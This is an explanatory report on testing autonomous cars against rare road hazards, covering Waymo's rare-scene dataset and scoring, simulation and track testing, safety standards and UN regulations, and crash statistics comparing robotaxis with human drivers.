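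Koopman also doubts that every fix works. Retraining did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, and he speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove. He thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough edge cases, if it is possible at all.

The main reply is that a model doesn't have to meet every kind of hazard, because it generalises. A person who has never seen a bathtub on a motorway will still avoid one, and a model trained on sofas and mattresses might do the same. In Koopman's example, the 100,000 kinds would then fall into families, and a model that learned to handle one member could handle the rest. The disagreement is about how large these families are. A billion miles of driving would be enough to meet nearly all of them if each had 1,000 members, about 63% if each had 100, and less than a tenth if each had 10.

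Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that collecting more driving data may bring limited gains. In that model, learning scales worse with data when the distribution of situations is heavy-tailed and each situation has several acceptable responses, as in driving. Mobileye, which sells driving technology, expects deep networks to do worse than the model predicts, but calls this a conjecture.

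### Searching 6.4 million miles of driving

Once a company has recorded a rare hazard, such as a flooded road, it can test each new version of its software on the recording instead of waiting for another flood. But first it has to find the flood among millions of miles of uneventful driving, a step called log mining.

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues described how Waymo collected rare scenes for its public dataset, WOD-E2E. Waymo's software had already labelled the objects in its driving logs, their movements and the surrounding map. Waymo used rules to search those labels for situations such as a road closure that changed the route, or a pedestrian crossing where the view was poor. It used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects.

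In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, or roughly 2,070 miles (0.03% of the total). Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a public contest based on the dataset, gives 0.003%, which does not fit these figures.

Even 0.03% is one mile in about 3,100, so these scenes as a group are far more common than a hazard that a car meets once per million miles.

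The dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras. Waymo set aside 2,037 for training, 479 for validation (checking and tuning models) and 1,505 for the final test. Each segment belongs to one of 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, "spotlight" (difficult scenes picked by hand) and others.

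The "foreign object debris" category includes boxes, glass and metal on the road, but also animals, roadside fires, flooded roads and badly degraded roads. Road closures fall under the construction category. A model could therefore do well on debris by handling dogs and boxes, yet still drive into floods. Xu and colleagues do not give a separate count of flooded roads.

If the test scenes were split evenly, each category would have about 137, although debris is one of the three largest categories. If a model handled all 137 correctly, the rule of three would let us conclude only that its failure rate on such scenes was below about 2.2%.

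### What the search misses

The automatic search had a precision of 30%, the share of its results that reviewers kept. Nobody checked the discarded miles for rare scenes it had missed, so its recall is unknown and the true share of rare driving could be well above 0.03%.

Mining finds only what its rules or models can describe, and the rules depend on labels produced by perception software. If that software labels a sheet of floodwater as road and the car crosses it without trouble, nothing in the labels marks the scene as unusual. The search then misses the kind of scene engineers most need, one in which the software made a mistake.

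Engineers can also search for the consequences of a hazard, such as a jolt, a skid, hard braking or a request for remote assistance. They don't need to describe the hazard to do this, but they will miss any hazard that the car got past by luck.

Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the rules find 100 flooded roads, and a search for skids and sudden drag finds 50, including 20 that the rules also found. If the two searches are independent, 20 of 50 means the rules find about 40% of all floods, so the logs contain about 250. In practice, this estimate would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find the deep, obvious floods and miss the same shallow ones.

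### How Waymo scores a planned path

In the contest, a model receives the camera images up to a chosen moment, the car's recent motion and a route command such as "go left". It must plan the car's path for the next five seconds.

Scoring a plan by its distance from the path the car actually took can rank a worse plan above a better one. Suppose the recorded car passed a sofa on the left. A plan to pass on the right might end up three metres from the recorded path, while a plan to hit the sofa would be only a metre and a half from it.

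Waymo therefore asked trained raters to judge several paths for each scene. A model generated up to 64 paths, software narrowed these to about a dozen, and the raters chose three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points. It lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters could deduct more when a path combined faults. A path whose only fault was a near miss could score 8, the same as one with needless braking followed by needlessly slow driving.

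The Rater Feedback Score compares the model's plan with these three reference paths. For a reference path with rating s, the plan scores

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

where e is the plan's distance from the reference path divided by the permitted distance. The calculation treats distance along the road and distance to the side separately, and uses whichever gives the larger e. At 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, the permitted distances are:

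| Time into the plan | Along the road | To the side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

They shrink by half at walking pace. The plan's score is its best score over the three reference paths, averaged over the two times, and any score below 4 becomes 4. The overall score is the average of the 11 category scores.

If the best reference path has a rating of 8 and the plan strays 10% beyond the permitted distance at both times, e is 1.1 and the plan scores 8 × 0.1^0.1, or about 6.4. It scores 5.0 at 20% beyond, and the minimum of 4 from about 30%.

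These distances are generous for these hazards. If a reference path stops 3 metres short of a flood, a plan that stops 7 metres further on, 4 metres into the water, can get the same score. Waymo made the tolerance along the road this wide because distance is hard to estimate from camera images. A sideways difference of one metre is enough to put a wheel into a pothole that the reference path straddled.

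The minimum score of 4 also means that a few terrible plans barely lower a model's average. A model that scores 8.2 on 95% of scenes and gets the minimum for terrible plans on the other 5% averages 7.99.

### Results since 2025

That was the winning score in the 2025 contest. The winning model, described in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), was trained on 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.08 in May 2026. The best published result is 8.14, which *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported in October 2026 using a model called Alpamayo 1.5.

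Scores by category are available for some models. Those in the table come from a December 2025 copy of the leaderboard in *FROST-Drive* (2026) and from a comparison in *HERMES* (2026):

| Model | Overall | Debris, floods and bad roads | Construction | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | 8.14 | not given | not given | not given |
| DriveMA, larger version | 8.08 | not given | not given | 7.17 |
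| Poutine | 7.99 | 8.20 | 8.36 | 6.89 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 8.13 | 8.25 | 7.09 |
| UniPlan | 7.78 | 8.08 | 8.56 | 6.92 |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 7.88 | 8.67 | 6.73 |
| HERMES | 7.39 | 7.40 | 7.66 | 6.44 |
| OpenEMMA | 6.32 | 6.08 | 6.33 | 5.51 |

The better models score higher on debris and construction than they do overall, and all of them do worst on the hand-picked spotlight scenes. The higher scores are surprising because research models detect floods and small objects poorly. The models may score well on debris because the right response is often to slow down a little or shift slightly to one side, which the tolerances make easy to match.

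The car's own motion may also reveal the hazard. Raters chose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to react, and the model receives the car's last four seconds of movement. If the car is braking, continuing to brake is a good guess even if the model hasn't detected the hazard. In tests on the validation scenes, removing past motion cut the HERMES model's score from 6.81 to 5.51, while removing its written descriptions of the hazards cut it only to 6.21. Some of the larger drop is expected, because a model needs past motion to know the car's speed. Testing a model on past motion without images would help separate the two explanations.

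The leading models' plans now score about as well as the recorded driving. On the validation scenes, the paths the cars took scored 8.13, and an early version of Poutine scored 8.12. The benchmark can therefore show little improvement over the recorded driving unless models begin to match the raters' favourite paths more often than the recorded cars did.

Several teams also trained their models on the score, using the rated validation scenes, which raised Poutine's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. This teaches a model what raters like, but also how to exploit the scoring tolerances. A higher average doesn't guarantee progress on the hardest scenes either. The larger version of DriveMA scored higher than the smaller one overall (8.08 against 8.06) but lower on the spotlight scenes (7.17 against 7.25).

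The results offer some support for the idea that training in one situation helps a model drive in others. A version of Poutine trained only on the Japanese recordings scored 7.74 on the validation scenes, against 7.95 for one trained only on Waymo's rare scenes and 5.59 for a similar model with no driving training. Seo and Joa's model was trained with a different car and cameras. They left it unchanged, converted the images and paths by fixed rules, and added a small controller that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. On scenes held back from training, the controller raised the score only from 8.24 to 8.30, so nearly all of the performance came from the original model.

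But ordinary Japanese driving may have been good preparation because the benchmark mostly rewards ordinary driving skill. Neither result shows that a model can handle a kind of hazard absent from its training data. A direct test would remove every flood from the training data and score the model on floods alone. The nearest evidence is discouraging. The network trained on puddles in the FRED dataset did badly on real floods, though its training data came from only one drive.

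### What a five-second plan leaves out

The Rater Feedback Score is an open-loop measure. The model plans once from a recorded moment, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. In closed-loop testing, the car follows the plan, and the model has to plan again from wherever the car ends up. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that real driving is closed-loop, since every scene a driver meets results partly from the driver's earlier mistakes.

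An open-loop score can miss a fatal planning fault. Suppose a car is doing 40 mph and the best reference path begins to slow gently, at 1 metre per second squared. The model plans the same braking but starts it one second later. Its plan is 2.5 metres ahead of the reference path after three seconds and 4.5 metres ahead after five, both within the tolerance, so it gets full marks. But a real car makes a new plan many times a second, and if every plan puts off braking for another second, the car never brakes.

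The five-second limit also matters because a car at 40 mph covers only 89 metres in that time, or 77 if it slows gently. A plan that slows for a flood 100 metres ahead therefore scores the same whether the car would then stop or drive into the water. The robotaxi in San Antonio slowed and kept going, so an early part of its approach might have scored well.

Small errors can also build up once a model that copies human driving leaves the situations that the human driver was in (*LaWanle*, 2026). A car half a metre too far left has a slightly unfamiliar view, steers slightly worse, and drifts further. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop measures often penalise reasonable alternatives and don't include reactions from other road users. Waymo's three reference paths make it less likely that a reasonable alternative is penalised, but they don't add those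 reactions.

How much this matters depends on the measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on recorded scenes and in a simulator. Distance from the recorded path had no clear relationship with driving quality in the simulator. A score that included collisions, progress and staying on the road correlated with simulated driving quality at 0.90, though some methods ranked differently on the two measures. Eight methods are too few to settle the question, and the study did not include the Rater Feedback Score.

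Seo and Joa found that removing the model's written reasoning brought its plans 3.3% closer to the recorded paths by their measure, but the model did worse when it had to drive in a simulator. It passed 243 of 300 scenes, down from 252, and caused 21 collisions, up from 13. Each version drove each scene only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

Waymo has tested its own score against a simulator. In a supplement to their paper, Xu and colleagues made a simulated car follow each rated path while other road users reacted to it. The highest-rated path was also the best by the simulator's measures in 82% of cases. The recorded-distance measure picked the best path in 51% of cases, and choosing at random among three paths would do so in about 33%.

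They conclude that the score is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety. The experiment supports the narrower claim that raters are good at recognising which of several fixed paths will turn out well. The simulated car did not plan its own path, so it could not drift off course or delay braking. The measures Xu and colleagues list include collisions, leaving the road and going the wrong way, but not entering deep water or hitting a pothole.

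Xu and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop scoring is a limitation. They chose it because simulating realistic camera images for every scene would have taken too much computing power.

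## Can simulation and test tracks stand in for real hazards?

A fleet might meet a flooded underpass once per million miles, but engineers can simulate 300 of them in an afternoon and repeat the tests for every new version of the software. The results depend on whether the simulated water, road and traffic behave like real ones. Engineers can edit a recorded drive, build a scene in a simulator, have a neural network generate one, or take a real car to a closed track, and each method leaves doubt about a different part of the test.

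### Editing a recorded drive

The simplest method starts with a recording from a real street. Engineers add something to it, such as a box in the lane, and let the software drive through the scene. Everything else stays the same, so if the car behaves differently, the box is probably the reason.

But the recording matches only how the original car drove. Suppose that car was travelling at 40 mph with a van 25 metres behind. The simulated car brakes for the box at 4 metres per second squared. The recorded van never slowed, so after 3.5 seconds it hits the car from behind, a collision an attentive driver would have avoided. Engineers can replace the recorded van with a simulated driver, but the result then depends on how realistically that driver brakes.

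The camera images have a similar limit. If the simulated car swerves two metres to the left, the software has to work out what the car's cameras would have recorded from there. It can reconstruct the scene in 3D from the recorded images, but Waymo notes that the reconstruction fails if the new route differs too much from the original, because parts of the scene are missing from the recording.

Some hazards are also much easier to add than others. A pothole 30 metres away changes only about two rows of pixels on the example camera used in earlier sections. The software would have to recreate all the reflections and the missing and misplaced lidar points to add a flood.

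### Building the scene from scratch

A physics-based simulator builds the whole scene from three-dimensional models. It calculates what the car's sensors would record, moves the car according to equations for its tyres and suspension, and lets other vehicles react to it. Engineers can set the exact depth of a pothole, then repeat the test with only that changed. Most academic researchers use CARLA, which is free.

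A simulator includes only the physics programmed into it. The car in the earlier flood example floats once the water is about 28 centimetres above its underside. At half that height, the tyres have already lost about half their load and therefore about half their grip for braking and steering. If the simulator displays the water but models a dry road, the car keeps all its grip, drives through and passes the test, and a system trained there by trial and error would learn to drive into floods.

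A simulation's usefulness depends as much on which scenes it includes as on its physics. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, describe RoadTailBench, a set of 125 CARLA test cases from April 2026 that recreates hazards found in road inspection records. The cases cover 14 categories of hazard on city, suburban, mountain and highway roads. The paper names five of these categories: misleading signs, badly worn lane markings, missing guardrails, bends with short sight lines, and objects that intrude into the space vehicles need. These five are mostly faults in a road's design or upkeep, and none covers potholes, standing water or loose debris.

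Language models combined these 14 hazards with complications such as glare, fog, heavy rain, lorries blocking the view, aggressive merging and pedestrians stepping out from blind spots. Taking one hazard at a time, those six complications alone allow 14 × 2⁶ = 896 combinations, so 125 cases can cover at most about a seventh of them. Some cases isolate a single element of a hazard, which should help engineers find the cause of a failure.

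Zheng and colleagues report running several driving algorithms through the cases without advance information about the hazards, but they do not name the algorithms or give scores. The benchmark is a useful list of bad roads, but no public evidence yet shows how well any system handles them.

### Swapping one obstacle for another

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue in *Fail2Drive* that most CARLA benchmarks test models on the same kinds of scene they trained on, so a high score may only show that a model has memorised them. To check, they built 100 pairs of short routes and scored models on them. In each pair, one route contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the same location and traffic but makes one change, such as replacing a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one. The pairs cover 17 kinds of change.

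The table shows the share of routes that each model completed successfully:

| Model | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
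| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Hand-written rules | Simulator's own data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Changing the routes cut the success rates of the seven trained models by 22.8% on average. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended a program with hand-written rules to handle the new scenes, and it completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were drivable.

For individual kinds of change, the score combines the success rate with a measure that falls when the car breaks traffic rules or hits something, up to a maximum of 100. When the lane contained obstacles that the models had not trained on, the four best models scored between 11 and 23. They already had difficulty steering round obstacles on the standard routes, but these scores were far lower. In one scene, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, yet the model did not mark it as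 an object.

PlanT 2.0 scored 12 on the same obstacles, although the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. Better sensors could not have helped it steer round them. TransFuser++ made a similar error when vehicles blocked the whole road. In one run it detected a vehicle correctly but then planned to continue at full speed.

Small changes to roadworks caused equally large drops. TransFuser++ scored 33 at a construction site with the main warning sign in place and 0 without it. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed but the sign stayed. Both seem to have learned to react to one familiar object rather than to the blocked lane, and real road crews do not always set out the same objects.

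All four models, including the one with lidar, failed when a wall blocked the road. In four of the five cases, the wall had a life-size picture of a road on it. The models' scores fell from about 100 to 0, so they must also have failed the fifth case, the one without a picture. Changes that required no reaction, such as roadworks in the next lane, caused much less trouble, although PlanT 2.0 swerved widely round a mailbox on the centre line.

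These scores do not predict how well a robotaxi would drive. The models learned from CARLA's small set of objects, while robotaxi companies train theirs on recordings from real streets. Each kind of change appears on only about six routes, and each model drove each route three times. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because a system trained on real images could fail in CARLA because the computer graphics look unfamiliar, yet drive well on real roads.

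If a model completes a standard simulated route but fails a changed version of it, the graphics are unlikely to be the reason. A company could test for floods the same way, by comparing how its software drives the same street when it is dry and when it is flooded.

### The Waymo World Model

A generative world model is a neural network that produces sensor data for an imagined scene as a simulated car moves through it, without anyone having to build the scene by hand. In February 2026, Waymo presented one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images along with lidar data in the format of Waymo's own sensors.

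Engineers can control the model in three ways. A text instruction can change the weather or the time of day, or describe a new scene. A layout can set the shape of the road, the traffic lights and how other road users behave. Driving inputs can send the car along a different route from the recorded one, to test what would have happened if it had chosen differently. According to Waymo, the picture stays realistic on these new routes where reconstructed scenes stop looking real.

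Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way across the road, and a suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in still floodwater. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but does not say how many involve floods. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

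About two months later, a real Waymo car drove into deep floodwater in San Antonio. The demonstration showed that Waymo could generate a flood, not that it had tested each version of its software on hundreds of them, so the incident does not show that the world model failed. Waymo did not report what the software did in the cul-de-sac, or whether driving into the water would have counted as a failure.

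The flood in the cul-de-sac was standing water on a slow street, whereas the San Antonio car was on a 40 mph road. Waymo's recall covers only the software's behaviour on faster roads, so the software could have passed every test on slow streets and still had this defect.

Waymo says the car had detected the water, so engineers could have tested for this fault without realistic images or other simulated sensor data. They could have given the planner a description of a flooded lane, then varied the car's speed, the estimated depth of the water and the distance to the vehicle behind. Waymo has not said whether it ran such tests before April, so outsiders cannot tell whether it never tested for the fault or tested and missed it.

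Realistic images matter more for testing whether the car detects water, but they do not make the rest of the data realistic. Ordinary video contains no lidar measurements, so the model had to learn how lidar behaves over water during Waymo's further training. If that training included few floods, which is likely for a company that keeps its cars away from them, the lidar points over simulated water are largely a guess. If the model put solid points on the water's surface, as if it were asphalt, it would remove one of the few clues a real flood gives. The announcement does not mention radar, tyre grip or buoyancy.

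A flood generated from a text prompt probably has no definite depth. In the CARLA simulator, an engineer can set the water to 40 centimetres, but a prompt for "deep water" does not fix the height of the road underneath, so nobody can say whether the car should have crossed.

Waymo's model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar data. Residents often film floods, so this could supply many realistic scenes. The model would still have to invent the lidar points, and the water's depth would be unknown unless somebody had measured it.

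Waymo could check the simulation model by generating a copy of a real flood that it had recorded but not used in training, then running the same perception software on the recording and the copy. If the software detected the real water from 25 metres away and the generated water from 60, the simulated tests would be too easy.

### Real water on a closed track

Testing on a closed track removes most doubts about the physics, because the car, its sensors and the water are real. Engineers can put a dummy object in the lane, flood a dip to a measured depth or cut a pothole of known size, then send the car towards it at a chosen speed, although the surroundings may still be unrealistic.

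Dummy debris has to be soft enough not to wreck the car. A painted foam block may look like steel on camera and has a solid shape that lidar can detect, but it reflects radar far more weakly than steel does. The test would then unfairly penalize software that uses radar to judge whether an object is hard.

A detector that relies on sky reflections could work very well on a flooded lane in open ground but miss a flooded city street. Clean water over smooth concrete may also look different from muddy water over broken asphalt.

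If the fleet stores pothole locations, a car may slow down for a pothole built on a test track after the first run because the hole is on its map. Engineers therefore have to clear that record or move the hole.

Track tests are slow as well. Five depths of water, four speeds, three kinds of lighting and three backgrounds make 180 combinations. Running each combination five times, at ten minutes a run and eight hours a day, takes about 19 days. Repeating the tests for the next version of the software would take another 19 days.

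Engineers can save time by using the track to check the simulator instead of testing every combination on the track. Suppose they pick 60 simulated passes at random, repeat them on the track, and the real car passes all 60. By the rule of three from the previous section, up to 5% of simulated passes could still be failures on the track. Only more track runs or a better simulator could reduce that 5%, because another million simulated passes would contain the same errors.

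Comparing measurements gives more information than comparing passes and failures. Suppose the simulated car first detects the water from 60 metres away on average, and the real car from 48 metres, with individual real runs typically differing from that average by 6 metres. After 20 runs, the real average is uncertain by only about 1.3 metres, so the 12-metre gap is not due to chance. At 40 mph on a wet road, the car in the earlier example needed about 49 metres to stop. It would stop in time in the simulator but often end up in the water on the track.

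Even a simulator that matches the track perfectly may not match a street. Engineers therefore also need recordings of real floods.

### What counts as evidence about an unlisted hazard?

ISO 21448, the standard for equipment that works as designed but still falls short, separates scenarios the developer knows about from those it doesn't. For known scenarios, the standard's contents list (ISO, 2022) has separate entries for checking the sensors, the planning algorithm and the car's physical response, followed by the whole system. Simulators and tracks suit this work because engineers can choose the hazard and repeat it. Floods are a known scenario, since Waymo cars had been getting stuck in them since at least 2025.

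Unknown hazards need another kind of evidence, because nobody can build a test for something they have not thought of. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADS & AD*, a report from the standards association ASAM, describes the goal as making the chance of meeting further unknown, unsafe scenarios "sufficiently low", so the developer has to estimate that chance.

Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of event seen exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will occur. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and meets 60 dangerous surprises of 35 kinds, 20 of which appear only once. The estimated rate of new kinds is about 20 per 10 million miles, or one every 500,000 miles. If only two kinds had appeared once, the estimate would be one every 5 million miles.

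The Good-Turing estimate works only with real driving. In a simulator, engineers decide which hazards appear and how often, so the number of new ones reflects their choices. If a language model or world model generates a hazard that nobody had considered, engineers can still add it to the list and test it in a simulator, but this does not show how common the hazard is. Even with real driving, the estimate counts only the new hazards that somebody noticed.

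UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers must attach measurable indicators to their claims and keep tracking them after release, but the standard does not set a number of test miles or a pass mark. A developer might claim that its cars meet a new kind of dangerous surprise less than once per million miles. If the fleet then met three in a month of 500,000 miles, the developer would have to revise the claim. Tracking the indicators makes overconfidence easier to detect, but only after the cars are on public roads.

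### The United Nations rules

The new United Nations rules also rely on safety cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the worldwide version requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case for the entire driving task. They also have to monitor their vehicles after release and report on them. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts depend more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

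That approach suits hazards nobody has listed, since a fixed set of tests could not include them. It also makes the assessor's job harder. Checking whether a car stops before a test pool is simple, but judging whether a manufacturer has searched hard enough for unknown hazards takes expertise and access to its data.

The rules include criteria for the credibility of virtual test tools, according to UN News. An amendment proposed on 10 June 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they use. For floods, useful documentation would state whether the simulator models buoyancy and lidar reflections from water. Guidance on what evidence to provide was still on the agenda in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

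The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026 as two regulations under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the 62 countries in that agreement have six months to object. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object, which seems unlikely because the June vote was unanimous. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes an official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027. Once it does, manufacturers in one member country will be able to sell approved cars in the others without further checks.

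The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules on automated driving but cautioned against treating them as proof that the technology is safe. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls them the start of an evolving framework.

The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement and voted on the other regulation, which has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin a process to adopt some or all of it into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Waymo's robotaxis in the United States will therefore need a safety case under the UN rules only if the country adds that requirement to its own rules.

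## Do automated cars handle these hazards worse than people do?

People also hit debris, drive into floodwater and bend wheels in potholes. A fair comparison requires knowing how often people and robotaxis fail when they meet a hazard, but no published statistics seem to give that rate for either. The available evidence consists of national estimates for people, an overall crash comparison for Waymo, and federal crash reports that seldom identify the hazard.

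### The human record

Debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States between 2018 and 2023, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). National crash databases have no code for debris, only for "non-fixed objects", which can include wreckage from the same crash. The researchers therefore read 901 Michigan police reports to find what share of possible debris crashes really involved debris, then applied that share to the national totals. The share was 74% for crashes without injuries but only 28% for fatal and serious ones.

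| What happened | Crashes a year | Injuries a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object fell from a vehicle or was thrown up by one | 23,284 | 2,237 | 17 |
| A vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 1,852 | 20 |
| A driver avoided an object, then crashed | 5,764 | 1,378 | 35 |
| Total | 53,287 | 5,467 | 72 |

The estimated death toll has a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 89, but the error could be larger if police in other states fill in their forms differently.

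Crashes after an avoidance manoeuvre accounted for 49% of the deaths and were about seven times as likely to kill someone as collisions with an object in the road. Part of that gap may be due to speed, since drivers may swerve more often when going fast, and these figures also leave out successful swerves. The foundation's older figure for the share of deaths was 37%, but it has since changed its method, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

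The best figures for floods are death counts. The National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026) and *2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2025) cover the last two years in the table, and the Butler Eagle's *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities* gives the agency's counts for the other three.

| Year | US flood deaths | Deaths in vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
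| 2021 | 146 | 79 | 54% |
| 2022 | 105 | 39 | 37% |
| 2023 | 79 | 42 | 53% |
| 2024 | 145 | 34 | 23% |
| 2025 | 230 | 66 | 29% |

Floods kill an average of 52 people in vehicles each year. The share of flood deaths that occur in vehicles depends heavily on how many people floods kill elsewhere. It was low in 2025 partly because 42 people died while camping in Texas, even though more people died in vehicles that year than in any of the previous three.

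These counts do not separate drivers who chose to enter the water from people caught on the road as it rose. Research on Texas suggests that this choice matters. Of the people who have died in floods there since 1959, 86% had driven or walked into the water, according to ProgramBusiness. The San Antonio Observer reports that drivers underestimate the water's depth and force, and that 6 inches (15 centimetres) can make a car lose control and 18 inches (46 centimetres) can sweep it away.

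None of these figures include drivers who stalled in a flood and waded out, so there is no human count to compare with the empty Waymos that got stuck in San Antonio and Atlanta.

There is even less data on potholes. A driver who bends a wheel usually pays for a repair without calling the police, so crash statistics miss most of the damage. Repair bills and insurance claims would capture more of it, but they would not show how many potholes drivers had avoided.

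### How Waymo arrived at 82%

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is a difference of 841 crashes.

Waymo did this analysis itself and has published the data. The method builds on peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The analysts calculate the human rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

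The human rate includes an upward adjustment because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed. That matches the adjusted reduction in injury crashes, but the airbag comparison needs no adjustment for underreporting.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city, from 76% fewer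 in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The method may understate Waymo's advantage, since many people do not report crashes they should.

### What the average leaves out

Debris causes such a small share of injuries that even handling it very badly would barely change the 82%. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. At that mileage, the AAA estimate works out to one debris crash per 60 million miles and one injury per 585 million. Human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had between four and five debris crashes, with at most an even chance that anyone was hurt.

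If Waymo's cars were ten times as likely as human drivers to injure someone in a debris crash, that would add about four injury crashes to the roughly 182 they have had, and lower Waymo's advantage over human drivers by less than half a percentage point. Deaths in flooded vehicles are even rarer. Human drivers average about one per 60 billion miles, which is more than 200 times the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

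The comparison also omits some of the places where the worst failures happened. It covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, but not San Antonio, where the flood swept a Waymo into a creek. It also excludes freeways, where Waymos drove into closed lanes and where a car has the least time to react to debris. The human figures cover the whole year, including storms during which Waymo had paused its service. Including those storms probably makes Waymo look safer by comparison, though nobody has published how many human injury crashes happen during the pauses.

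Most of the failures with floods and closed lanes injured nobody, and many were not crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Under that definition, a robotaxi has not crashed if it blocks an ambulance or drives through a work zone without touching anything.

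If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide as a result, its operator may have to report the crash. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers also exclude vehicles that weren't touched. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it omits injuries that a badly placed stop can cause in collisions between other vehicles.

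Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected for human drivers. Hitting a ladder or falling into a trench would usually count as a single-vehicle crash, so such accidents have rarely injured anyone in or around a Waymo. But the human figure also includes crashes in which drunk or drowsy drivers ran off the road, so the difference does not show that Waymo's cars are better at avoiding such hazards.

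A car prone to phantom braking, such as stopping for empty bags and shallow puddles, should get hit from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. Needless stops may have caused some of those crashes, but not enough to push the rate above the rate for human-driven cars. Their data end in 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

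### What a federal crash report records

The reports that companies file with NHTSA could supply some of the missing counts if they identified the hazard. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the fields that companies filled in until June 2025. Only roadworks had a code of their own:

| Hazard | Closest code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole | "Other, see Narrative" | Any unusual road condition without its own code |
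| Standing water | "Wet" | Every street after rain |
| Debris | "Traffic Incident", which includes spilled cargo | Earlier crashes and broken-down vehicles |
| Closed or altered road | "Work Zone" | All marked roadworks, even those already on the car's map |

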